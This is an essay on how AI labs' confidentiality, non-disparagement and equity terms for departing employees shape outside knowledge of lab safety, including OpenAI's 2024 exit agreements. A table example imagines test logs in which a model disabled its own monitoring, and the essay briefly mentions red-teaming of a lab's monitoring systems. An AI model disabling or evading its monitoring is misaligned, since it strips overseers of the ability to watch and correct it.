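# How the treatment of departing employees affects what outsiders learn about safety at AI labs

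## What a departing employee knows and what governs its release

People who work at an AI lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, have safety knowledge that outsiders cannot look up. They know which dangers the lab tested for, what went wrong, how well the safeguards work and whether the company kept its commitments. When they leave, they take some of this knowledge with them. How much of it reaches regulators, researchers, the press and the public may depend on the terms they leave on, how the company treats them as they leave and the ties they keep afterward.

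What departing employees know matters to outsiders because labs publish so little of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that most of what outsiders know about a lab's practices is what the lab released, by choice or because a rule required it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers had rewritten their indicators and added companies, but some companies had also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. Companies tended to publish the results of safety tests, but often with too little about the method for anyone else to repeat them.

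Outsiders can see even less of the models that labs use internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's SB 53 requires developers to submit regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, but does not specify what they must disclose about the models themselves. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee these systems but could compel its disclosure only through oversight. The problem may grow, since half of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves.

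An outsider can learn a lot about a lab if the lab gives them access. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Such access requires the lab's consent, but a former employee already has inside knowledge. In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that as long as governments lack effective oversight, people like them are among the few who can hold the companies to account.

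Current employees also disclose what they know, perhaps more often than those who have left. A whistleblower is an insider or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The standard definition in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also includes former members of an organization. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries and found that at least 77% of these insiders first reported while still in the job. The cases came from lists of well-known whistleblowers, so the figure doesn't show how many people left knowing something and kept quiet.

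### Four kinds of safety knowledge

Take an imaginary researcher, Ines, who tests models for dangerous abilities at an imaginary lab. Two sorts of promise can limit what she says about the work. A confidentiality clause, often called an NDA (for non-disclosure agreement), is a promise not to reveal the employer's non-public information. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticize the employer, even with true statements or public facts. "Silence clause" means either one. How far each reaches depends on its wording, but typical versions fall on her knowledge roughly like this:

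| Kind | What Ines has | Confidentiality clause | Non-disparagement clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and data | Test logs in which a model disabled its own monitoring | Covers them | Covers publishing them if they make the lab look bad |
| Specific facts | The lab skipped a planned test before a release | Covers the fact while it is non-public, and sometimes afterward | Covers it if it reflects badly on the lab |
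| Judgments | The lab's leaders do not take a certain risk seriously | Covers only the non-public facts behind the judgment | Covers it squarely |
| Know-how | How to build a test that a model will not recognize as a test | Often covers it on paper; general skill is contested | Does not cover it |

The law already protects trade secrets, which are roughly information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable care to keep secret. Hrdy and Seaman found in *Beyond Trade Secrecy* that confidentiality agreements almost always cover more than trade secrets. Many extend to public information and to a worker's general knowledge and skill. The agreements forbid using the information as well as disclosing it, and they almost never expire. Most provide for an injunction (a court order to stop), and nearly half make the worker liable for legal fees. Of 446 such agreements,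 about 40% did not expressly exclude information that is public or generally known in the industry, according to ProMarket's *Confidentiality Agreements Can Act Like Noncompetes* (2024). Those 446 came from trade secret lawsuits, and employers who sue may write stricter contracts than most.

Under a confidentiality clause alone, Ines can say that she is worried but not what about, so her listeners cannot check her judgment. If she has also signed a non-disparagement clause, she cannot voice the worry either. She can still praise the lab under both clauses, as long as she reveals no secrets.

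Know-how is the awkward case because Ines cannot leave her skill at building tests behind when she goes, and outside testers would gain a great deal from it. Lawyers generally accept that a worker keeps her "general skill and knowledge". The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Protecting Trade Secrets Throughout The Employment Life Cycle* (2022), a guide by trade secret lawyers, tells employers not to claim it, and adds that many employers do not know exactly where their secrets end and their employees' skill begins. If the lab cannot tell the two apart, Ines is unlikely to be able to either, and she may avoid saying things she is legally free to say. A chilling effect is this kind of silence about lawful speech, caused by fear or uncertainty.

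### From hiring to a year after leaving

Ines signs a confidentiality agreement in her first week, before she knows anything about the lab's risks, so she cannot judge what she is promising. The agreement may contain a carve-out, an exception to a silence clause that allows, for example, reports to a regulator. The lab may also give her a whistleblowing policy, which sets out how staff can raise concerns, who investigates them and how staff are protected.

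Both of these should make it easier for her to speak later if she remembers and believes them, which is not certain. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes interviews in which a large share of lab insiders did not know or understand their company's reporting system. Some employees suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or was a trap. AIWI gives no figures and was pressing labs to publish their policies, so this evidence is only suggestive. Some companies still lack a public whistleblower policy, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) advised three of the nine AI companies it graded to establish and publicize one.

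Part of Ines's pay comes as shares under an equity plan, the rules for who gets shares and what they may do with them. She earns the shares over several years, and those she has already earned are her vested equity. Her lab is private, so she cannot sell them on a stock exchange. If the plan lets the company buy back departing employees' shares at a low price, or decide which holders may sell, she has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if the plan has no rules about speech. A plan that gives the company no such power over vested equity removes that reason.

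After three years Ines resigns. During her notice period, the weeks between telling the lab and her last day, she begins to lose access to the documents. The law firm Proskauer's *Best Practices for Employers in Trade Secret Litigations* advises employers to cut off a departing employee's thumb drives, upload services and external email at this point. For people with high access to trade secrets, the notice may also trigger monitoring of their email and hard drive. Copying the test logs to take home would be reckless. But while Ines is still an employee, she can write a memo that describes her concern and points to the logs, and send it to people inside the lab who are allowed to read them, which will be harder after she leaves.

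The next step is the exit interview, a conversation or survey in which an employer asks a departing employee about the job and the reasons for leaving. It could be the lab's easiest way to hear about the skipped test, since the person leaving no longer needs a promotion. Employers can also use it to protect confidential information. Seyfarth's *Digital Exfiltration and Departing Employees*, a law firm's slides from June 2026, recommends using the interview to remind leavers of their continuing obligations, have them sign their confidentiality acknowledgments again, and get written certification that they have returned or deleted company material. An attorney's checklist from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, gives much the same advice. So the person who asks Ines what troubled her may also remind her not to discuss it. How useful her answer is to the lab depends largely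 on whether anyone passes it on or it stays in her personnel file.

The lab then offers Ines a separation agreement, a contract that usually gives a departing employee money or another benefit in exchange for promises. She would get three months' pay. In return, she would repeat her confidentiality promise, accept a non-disparagement clause and give a general release, which is a promise not to sue the employer over past events. A release doesn't forbid any speech, but she would give up such lawsuits, which are one way facts and documents enter the public record. The agreement may also require her to keep its terms secret, in which case outsiders can't tell whether she is quiet because she has no complaint.

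Ines has more say here than she had at hiring. She can turn the money down or ask for an exception for safety concerns. The law also voids some silence clauses in some circumstances, but she may not know which, and she would have to pay a lawyer to find out before the lab's deadline.

On her last day, a departing employee posts a farewell message to a few hundred colleagues. If her separation offer is still open, she writes it with three months' pay in mind. A warm send-off can also make criticism feel ungrateful, though it may leave her able to call a former manager and raise a problem privately. After a cold one, she may feel freer to speak, but outsiders may attribute what she says to resentment. They should be slow to do so, because resentment and moral motives often went together in Beri and Baker's cases. They found signs of a grudge in at least a third of the cases and moral motives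 in at least 87%.

Eight months later the lab arranges a tender offer, which lets holders of shares in a private company sell them. If the company can choose who takes part, Ines has had a reason to say nothing for those eight months, with or without a silence clause. Once she has sold her shares, the money makes it easier for her to speak, because it could pay for legal advice or a year without a salary.

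In the meantime Ines has needed a reference, and her old lab may have written to her new employer. Proskauer recommends doing this to tell the next employer about the leaver's ongoing obligations. Whistleblowing hurt the careers of 43% to 57% of the people Beri and Baker studied (the range reflects cases with missing information), and they expect the social harm to be high in an industry as tight-knit as AI. A new employer can also make it easier to speak. If Ines joins a group that tests models, talking about risk becomes part of her job.

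A year after an employee leaves, her knowledge is becoming outdated because the lab has released new models that she never tested. Lunches with old colleagues keep her roughly up to date, but they also make it harder for her to criticize the lab publicly. Doing so could end those friendships and bring suspicion on whoever she last had lunch with.

### Who might hear it

Suppose Ines decides to tell someone about the skipped test. She could tell the company's board, a regulator, an outside evaluator (an independent organization that tests the lab's models), a journalist, or the public directly. A single contract term can prevent her from telling one of these but not another.

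Telling the board usually raises the fewest problems under a confidentiality clause, because the information stays inside the company. The board can also act fastest, if it wants to. *Right to Warn* objects that broad confidentiality agreements let its signatories raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them.

A carve-out for reports to government lets a departing employee go to a regulator, but its wording determines what they can report. Bommasani and colleagues observe that releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy may be dangerous without being illegal. If the carve-out covers only reports of illegal conduct, a report that the company skipped a safety test may fall outside it.

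That carve-out does not protect Ines if she talks to an outside evaluator. Labs show evaluators some things, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of disclosure, from only a list of safeguards to direct access to the safety systems. Ines might know what the list leaves out, but the lab's decision to show an evaluator a document does not release her from her own promise. She can more safely bring the evaluator her know-how by going to work there.

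The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scores company policies on whether they state that silence clauses cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. It separately scores whether they protect responsible disclosure to the media when internal and regulatory channels have failed or the danger is imminent. A policy can therefore score well on silence clauses but still offer little protection to employees who talk to journalists.

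Some information can be better kept from the public. Details of how a lab monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring, and Charnock and colleagues would give the public summaries while letting regulators and trusted third parties see the sensitive parts. Signatories to the *Right to Warn* letter similarly accepted that, once there is an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, staff should use it first. They claimed the freedom to go public until such a process exists.

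People also change whom they tell over time. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the first reports went to someone inside the organization, but at least 83% of the last ones went outside. A contract that lets Ines approach only the board would allow her first report but forbid the outside report she is likely to make if the first one fails.

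## Theory: why exit terms should matter, and how they make silence hard to read

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organization they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to change it, which he called voice. He used loyalty to mean an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so more likely to complain first.

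Exit replaces voice when leaving is easy and the people who would have complained loudest leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which kept running badly even though shippers could switch to trucks. The railway lost the customers who cared most about good service, but it could survive without their money because the state backed it. Similarly, if a lab's most worried safety researchers resign quietly, one at a time, fewer people are left to object, and the lab may hardly notice if it can easily hire replacements.

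Exit strengthens voice when the employer wants employees to stay. Ines's manager has more reason to run the skipped test if Ines might resign over it, and much more if her whole team might. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2021), a study of officials in the first Trump administration, found that acting together was most powerful when senior officials threatened to resign as a group to deter an abuse.

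A high penalty for leaving keeps critics inside an organization, where they can only complain. But it also makes a threat to leave hard to believe, and Hirschman added that members may not dare even to make that threat where the organization punishes leaving severely. Ines faces this kind of penalty because she would forfeit her shares if she resigned before earning them.

A separation agreement with a silence clause makes it harder to speak out after leaving, but not harder to leave. Hirschman noticed that some people cannot fully leave an organization, because they go on living with what it does. An official who quits over a war, for example, still lives in the country that is fighting it. Such a person chooses between complaining from inside and complaining from outside. A researcher who thinks her lab's models endanger everyone faces the same choice, and the agreement discourages her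 from complaining from outside. It can also weaken her position before she leaves, because a manager who expects her to sign has less to fear from her resignation and so less reason to listen to her.

### Resigning in protest

Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck tested part of this on government officials in *Resignation in Protest* (1975), a survey of people who had left high office in the United States and Britain during the twentieth century. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official criticized the government publicly, clearly and by name between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro's *Book Review* (1976) reports their main figures:

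| | Resigners who protested | Protesters who regained an equal or higher post | Quiet resigners who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.7% | 3% | 20% |
| Britain | 53.8% | 45.2% | 41.7% |

Weisband and Franck explained the gap by what a resigner can fall back on. A British minister who resigns keeps a seat in Parliament, and so keeps a platform and a political career. An American cabinet member usually has neither, and depends on a governing class that values "team play". By analogy, a former lab employee should find it easier to speak from a job that does not depend on the labs' goodwill.

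Shapiro doubted that the American figures show a punishment for protest. A protester might have stayed out of government because the administration changed, or because she no longer wanted to serve. Quiet resigners might have returned because they were more open-minded to begin with. The definition also misclassifies some people. Thomas Jefferson would count as a quiet resigner, because he left Washington's cabinet without public criticism and spent two quiet years at home. But in the summer of 1793, while still in the cabinet, he had encouraged James Madison to reply publicly to a defense of the president's neutrality policy. Their work behind the scenes helped to found an opposition party, which Jefferson led in the 1796 election. These are good objections to treating the difference between 3% and 20% as a causal effect. They explain less well why British protesters returned as often as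 quiet resigners did, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

Davis (2017), in *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*, drew the bleak lesson from the book that officials should either dissent internally, even if it gets them fired, or leave quietly with a bland excuse. Many have since ignored that advice. Clark counted more than a hundred officials who resigned on principle during the first Trump administration. The watchdog group CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* found about 70 more early in the second. Neither count includes people who left silently, so they can't show whether protest has become more common than the 8.7% Weisband and Franck found.

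These officials could usually publish their reasons at once. The prosecutor Hagan Scotten, quoted in *Principled Resignation* (2026), told a superior that someone might eventually file the motion he had refused to file, "But it was never going to be me." The government had no shares of his to cancel. Officials also had an easier task in writing their letters than a lab researcher like Ines would, because her readers don't know about the skipped test. According to Clark, the officials mostly condemned policies and rhetoric on moral grounds, and the public could often already see what they were condemning.

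### The decision to speak

A simple formula separates the things that could keep Ines quiet. She speaks if

V > q × E + c

V is the value she places on speaking, measured by the money she would give up to do it. E is the money at stake, q is how likely she thinks she is to lose it, and c is the other harm speaking would do her, such as lawsuits and the loss of references, friendships and future jobs.

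Suppose she holds $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 10% chance that the lab would take it, or stop her from selling it, if she criticized the lab. Her expected loss is $200,000. Suppose c is $60,000 and V is $150,000. She would speak if there were no threat to her equity, because V exceeds c. The threat raises the amount V must exceed to $260,000, so she says nothing.

The threat changes the decision only for people whose V lies between $60,000 and $260,000. Someone who believes the lab is about to cause a disaster will probably speak anyway, and someone with a mild complaint would have stayed quiet even without the threat. Outsiders don't hear the concerns in the middle of the range, which may well include a skipped test or a broken promise.

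For many departing employees, the risk of losing their shares is a stronger deterrent than the expected loss suggests. If Ines has only $400,000 apart from her shares, losing them would wipe out most of her wealth. Under a standard model of caution about money, in which halving her wealth would hurt her equally whether she started rich or poor, she would pay about $390,000 to remove the 10% risk, nearly twice the expected loss.

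The q in the formula is Ines's belief, which may be wrong. A court might refuse to enforce the clause, or the lab might never dare to use it against a safety critic. If the true chance is 1%, the true expected loss is $20,000, but Ines still acts on $200,000. Workers often believe unenforceable clauses are binding, so an employer can silence them with a threat that would fail if anyone tested it. For the same reason, a lab's private decision never to enforce a clause changes nothing until former employees hear of it and believe it.

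The error can also run the other way. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a May 2024 post about the company's separation agreements, drew a comment from a former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR. This person had signed, but was "pretty sure it never occurred to me" that the company could take back the equity or block its sale. For this leaver q was roughly zero, and the commenter did not recall fear of losing money ever affecting a decision. The commenter still felt unable to criticize labs honestly outside a small trusted circle, and blamed confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power and a wish to remain a neutral expert. These reasons all belong in c or lower V. This is only one person's recollection, but it is a reason not to assume that the equity threat was the main reason leavers stayed silent.

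Part of c depends on what the listener does next. If Ines tips off a regulator in confidence and inspectors arrive the following week, the lab can guess that someone talked, and perhaps who. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* models this problem as a game in which the wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate if the authority steps in. If the authority responds too readily to reports, the wrongdoer can easily target these threats at people who report, and people stop reporting. A regulator could protect its sources by inspecting some labs without any tip, so that an inspection reveals less about who spoke.

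### What outsiders can infer from silence

Suppose an outsider starts with a 20% chance that a lab has a serious hidden safety problem. Several people have recently left. If they signed no silence clauses, the chance that at least one of them raises an alarm is 60% if there is a problem and 5% if there isn't. With silence clauses the figures fall to 10% and 1%. All of these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI labs. Applied to 1,000 such labs, they give:

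| | Labs with a problem | Labs without one | Chance of a problem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No clauses, someone speaks | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| No clauses, everyone is silent | 80 | 760 | about 10% |
| Clauses, someone speaks | 20 | 8 | about 71% |
| Clauses, everyone is silent | 180 | 792 | about 19% |

Without clauses, silence is reassuring because it lowers the outsider's estimate from 20% to about 10%. With clauses, it lowers the estimate only to about 19%, so the outsider learns almost nothing from it. An alarm remains nearly as credible, because the clauses cut true and false alarms by similar proportions, but outsiders hear far fewer alarms and learn of 20 problems instead of 120.

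Different inputs could make alarms more or less credible. If exit clauses deter people with grudges more than people with honest warnings, the alarms that remain are more reliable. A warning can also be more persuasive when the speaker sacrifices a lot to be free to give it, as the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo did when he gave up equity rather than sign a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. But the table treats all alarms as equally detailed, and a confidentiality clause can make them vaguer. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) complained that the charges around the *Right to Warn* letter "feel so thin", and noted that the signatories' agreements might be the reason. An outsider who can't check a warning will give it less weight than 71% suggests.

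Someone in a group of departing employees may well speak even if each of them is unlikely to. If ten people leave and each independently has a 9% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one does is about 60%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 10%. However, departing employees watch one another, so their choices are probably not independent. If all ten wait for someone else to go first, outsiders learn little more from their silence than from one person's.

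In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) model a potential abuser who faces several potential victims, each more willing to report if others will too. When the punishment for a convicted abuser is large, the abuser avoids harming many people at once, so a real victim has reason to think she is alone and hesitates to report. Someone who was not harmed has more reason to expect that another person was, and that this person would also report if she made a false accusation. True and false reports become almost equally likely, so reports carry almost no information. Reports of a skipped safety test should be less vulnerable to this problem, because colleagues on the same team saw the same thing. Ines knows that others can back her up, though she can't be sure they will.

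So far we have assumed that the outsider knows whether departing employees signed a silence clause. Often she doesn't, because the agreement itself may be secret. If she thinks a lab is equally likely to use silence clauses or not, she should take silence to mean a 14% chance of a problem. That estimate is too low for a lab that uses the clauses and too high for one that doesn't. A lab without them therefore has a reason to prove it, for instance by publishing its standard separation agreement. Once some labs do this, outsiders can reasonably suspect the others of using silence clauses.

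Outsiders faced this puzzle when employees left OpenAI in early 2024. William Saunders, who worked on the company's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in February and posted about his work there without giving a reason for leaving. *OpenAI Exodus* recounts that when asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". The answer is mildly suspicious, because someone who was free to speak and had no complaint could easily have said so. But he might also have disliked publicity or owed the company ordinary confidentiality.

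Even a lab's promise to release people from their clauses can be hard to verify. When OpenAI said it was releasing former staff, a commenter on *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that anyone still under the contract could not say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that people who were free should announce it, so that the silence of the rest would be more noticeable. This works only if free people usually announce it. One former employee replied that the release had covered criticism but apparently not the secrecy of the agreement, and had asked the company for permission before mentioning it. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had reported on the agreements, commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that most people who received a release made no immediate public statement. She was confident, from her contacts with former staff, that the company had released nearly everyone,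 but outsiders without those contacts could not have worked that out from the silence.

### Arguments for silence clauses

Employers have real reasons to restrict what former employees say. Most of these reasons support confidentiality much better than they support a ban on criticism.

Candor inside the firm is one of them. Researchers need to write alarming memos, argue over half-finished results and admit mistakes, and they will do less of it if they expect a colleague to publish the exchange. A confidentiality clause covering internal discussions protects this candor. A ban on criticism would also cover a former colleague's general verdict, such as "the leaders are careless", even if it quotes nobody. But it would also shield leaders from the consequences of ignoring the memos, which gives researchers less reason to write them.

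Shapiro's defense of quiet resignation is a better version of the argument. Dean Acheson left the Roosevelt administration in 1933 over economic policy without a public fight. In Shapiro's account, he made his disagreement plain to the president, who still had to answer to Congress and the voters. Private dissent may well carry more weight with a leader who does not have to defend himself in the newspapers. But the argument depends on the leader answering to someone else, and outsiders know too little about AI labs to hold their leaders accountable as Congress can a president.

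The need to protect trade secrets and dangerous information justifies restricting only that information. A lab has a strong claim to keep its training methods from competitors, and the public has an interest in keeping instructions for evading safeguards from criminals. A non-disparagement clause protects neither kind of information well. It would stop Ines from calling the lab reckless, which reveals no secret, but not from publishing its training methods, as long as she didn't disparage the lab. A commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* made the same distinction, supporting contracts that stop the spread of insights into AI capabilities and opposing those that forbid criticism of the companies. Some criticisms do contain dangerous facts, such as exactly where the monitoring fails, but a confidentiality clause already covers those facts.

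Only one of these reasons, protection from unfair attack, directly supports a ban on criticism. Listeners defer to former insiders, and a company may be unable to answer an accusation without revealing secrets or discussing someone's personnel record. Critics can also have bad motives. Shapiro thought Weisband and Franck had been far too trusting of their protesters, some of whom were ambitious or simply self-important. Defamation law covers false statements of fact but does little about a misleading selection of true ones or a harsh opinion.

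A clause that stops those attacks also stops fair criticism, and the company decides when to invoke it. With the illustrative figures in the table, silence clauses prevent 32 false alarms and suppress 100 true warnings. The public would benefit overall only if a false alarm did more than three times as much harm as a missed warning. This seems unlikely for serious safety problems, though someone who expects most departing employees to be vindictive would choose different figures. A narrower clause that forbade only statements the speaker knows to be false would give the company most of what it can fairly ask for.

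Defenders can also appeal to consent: Ines is an adult and may prefer three months' pay from the lab to the right to complain. She may also want the clause if it is mutual and stops the lab from criticizing her to future employers. This is a fair argument about the interests of the two parties, but it leaves out the people who would have learned about the skipped test, who signed nothing and receive none of the money. The argument is weaker still if the lab threatens equity that Ines has already earned, since she would then be giving up the right to complain in order to keep her own property.

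### How good treatment can keep people quiet

A lab could drop every silence clause and still hear little criticism from the people it treated well, because gratitude can keep them quiet without any pressure. In the formula, good treatment raises c. If a generous farewell and continuing friendships raise c from $60,000 to $200,000, it exceeds Ines's V of $150,000, and she stays quiet even with no clause and no threat to her equity.

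A lab on good terms with a former employee can also withdraw its goodwill if that person criticizes it. The former OpenAI employee at METR described informal powers ranging from "being a bit less excited to collaborate on research" to making life harder for a critic's colleagues. Someone who left on bad terms has already lost the collaboration, so this threat may worry them less.

Hope of return works in the same way, and Weisband and Franck's figures suggest it matters most where protesting makes return less likely. American officials who wanted another high post had good reason to leave quietly, but British ministers had much less, because protesters there came back about as often as anyone else. If a lab visibly rehired people who had criticized it, or funded their research, its other former employees could hope to return without staying quiet.

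Good treatment can also make it easier to speak. An employee who leaves on friendly terms has less reason to expect a lawsuit or a bad reference. If she knows the lab skipped a test, she will probably call her old manager first, and that may get the test run. But if the call satisfies her, the regulator never hears about the skipped test.

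## What AI labs' contracts have said

OpenAI's exit papers combined nearly every kind of pressure Ines might face. Outsiders learned this in May 2024 from two stories by Kelsey Piper of Vox, which *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes. On 17 May she reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticize OpenAI, and that even acknowledging the promise would break it. Five days later she published leaked copies of the papers.

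### What OpenAI asked people to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a kind of equity meant to give the holder a share of profits. Many employees earned more in units than in salary. Under the paperwork they signed on joining, they would lose their units, including vested ones, unless they signed a general release within 60 days of leaving. Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had given this condition much thought. They had little reason to, since a general release ordinarily doesn't restrict speech.

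When they resigned, they received a document with much more demanding terms. Suppose Ines's imaginary lab had copied the 2024 version, which OpenAI (2024) titled "General Release". Ines has $2 million in vested units. If she signs, she keeps them but gets nothing else, not even severance pay.

In return she agrees not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to any third party about the lab or its officers, directors, employees and equity holders. The clause has no end date and no exception for true statements. It covers only statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Ines could argue that she mentioned the skipped test to get it run, not to hurt anyone's reputation. But news of a skipped safety test hurts a lab's reputation whatever the speaker wanted, and she would be making this argument with $2 million at stake.

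A separate paragraph covers confidential information, which includes the usual trade secrets and computer programs but also the company's policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies". Ines would need written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any of it. The skipped test is clearly a practice, and the leaders' attitude to risk could count as a philosophy.

The departing employee must also keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". She may tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she is liable if any of them tells someone else. Read literally, the clause covers the agreement's terms but not its existence. In practice this hardly helps her, because she cannot explain why she is declining to comment without revealing a term.

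Secrecy also kept the agreement from people who had not yet resigned. An employee who knew about it could have asked for different terms at hiring, when she still had other offers, or complained together with colleagues. Most employees instead learned about the clause alone, after they had resigned.

If Ines breaks any of these promises, the lab can claim all the damages it suffers, its legal fees and the units. Signing therefore removes the risk of losing her $2 million in units for refusing to sign, but she could still lose them for something she says later. She could owe damages even after selling the units, and the amount has no upper limit. As *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out, a single critical blog post could in principle cost its author more than everything she owned.

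Disputes go to arbitration in San Francisco, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. Either side may still ask a court to order the other to stop doing something. If Ines challenged the clause and won in arbitration, other former employees might never hear about it and would keep obeying the clause.

The agreement was also one-sided. Ines gives up claims over anything that happened before she signed, expressly including those for whistleblowing, retaliation and defamation, as far as the law allows. If her manager had punished her for complaining about the test, she could no longer sue over it. The lab doesn't promise not to criticize her.

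### What the release still allowed

OpenAI's release made exceptions for filing charges with a state or federal agency, giving information to a claim, hearing or investigation before one, and disclosing sexual harassment. It also preserved rights under the National Labor Relations Act, the US law that protects workers who act together over their working conditions.

These exceptions were narrower than they look. The wording about giving information can be read as covering only cases already under way, and Ines would be starting a new one. "State or federal" leaves out foreign regulators, so the exceptions would not clearly cover a conversation with the British government's AI testers. They also don't cover talking to an outside evaluator or a journalist. If an agency or court ordered her to speak, she would have to notify the company's human resources department promptly and in writing, so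 the lab would learn who was talking. She also gave up her share of any money an agency recovered on her behalf. Whistleblowers later complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements broke federal law.

Someone who read the document with a lawyer might have concluded that it left enough room to approach a US agency. This would have been harder to see without one, because the document contained a long list of penalties and put the exception in a paragraph about not suing.

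### Seven days to decide

OpenAI's letter to departing employees gave them 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their units, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. A week is very little time to find a lawyer, explain an unusual kind of equity and negotiate, especially for someone who has just lost her salary.

Most former employees gave in. One who refused told Piper about what he called the company's "legal retaliation toolbox". After he declined the first agreement and found a lawyer, the company changed its threat from cancelling his equity to preventing him from selling it.

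This threat was easier to carry out, because people could sell their units only in the company's tender offers. If OpenAI left someone out of every offer, she would still own her units but could not sell them. The company could also truthfully say it had taken nothing away.

CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that OpenAI's rules let the company decide who took part in its stock sales. Former employees typically sold months after current ones, and in at least two offers they could sell no more than $2 million each, against $10 million for current staff. Former employees who had joined a competitor could not sell at all. A former employee with $10 million in units would have needed five such offers to sell everything, so at one offer a year she would have had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI for about five years.

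Another provision let the company buy back anyone's units at "fair market value", at any time and "in its sole and absolute discretion". Like the control over tender offers, this power applied whether or not the person had signed the release. A former employee who refused to sign was legally freer to criticize OpenAI than one who signed, but the company had the same control over whether she could sell her units.

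### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams for two years, mostly on forecasting, and announced in April 2024 that he had resigned. His first posts did not mention the exit agreement. On 11 May he confirmed in a comment on the forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign it, and said the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, news outlets valued the equity at between about $1.7 million and $2 million.

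He wrote that he wanted to retain his "ability to criticize the company in the future", though he was not yet sure what he would say and media attention scared him a bit. By refusing, he gave up most of his family's wealth and kept the right to state opinions and discuss public facts, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining OpenAI still bound him.

Kokotajlo may not have been the first employee to leave OpenAI without signing its non-disparagement agreement, although popular accounts say everyone before him signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists three other former employees, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, as free of the agreement because they hadn't signed it or because OpenAI had never offered it to them. Kokotajlo was the first to make the cost of refusing widely known. A quiet refusal would have left the system as it was, but his comment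 spread widely on social media, and Piper's first story cited it six days later.

### OpenAI's account and the documents

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of that story, as Piper later told an interviewer. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about canceling equity, and said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. He also wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

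Nobody has produced a case in which OpenAI canceled vested units, so the first of these claims may well be true. But it offers limited reassurance, because most former employees signed and OpenAI had no need to carry out its threat against them. Those who persisted faced a threat to their right to sell their units, and Altman's statement did not mention tender offers.

Altman's claim not to have known is harder to accept. The main document against it is a set of incorporation papers for the holding company that managed OpenAI's equity, which Business Insider summarized. Altman signed them on 10 April 2023, and according to Piper they contained several passages giving the company sweeping power over equity. Gizmodo read the leaked papers as suggesting that he did know. His signature proves that he approved the powers, but not that he knew his staff were using them to stop people from criticizing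 the company, since chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely.

Other executives were more directly involved with the exit papers. The 2024 letter to departing employees carries the names of Diane Yoon, who ran OpenAI's personnel department, and Jason Kwon, then its general counsel. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed releases. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February 2024 and begun to update its papers in April, but Piper found the old language in a document Lightcap had signed on 29 April. Even if Altman knew nothing until the news broke, some of the company's leaders had known about the problem for about three months and had kept using the old language.

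Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the clause at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The company reversed its policy the next day.

### What the reversal changed

OpenAI told former employees in a memo on 23 May that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed exit papers. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing clauses, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

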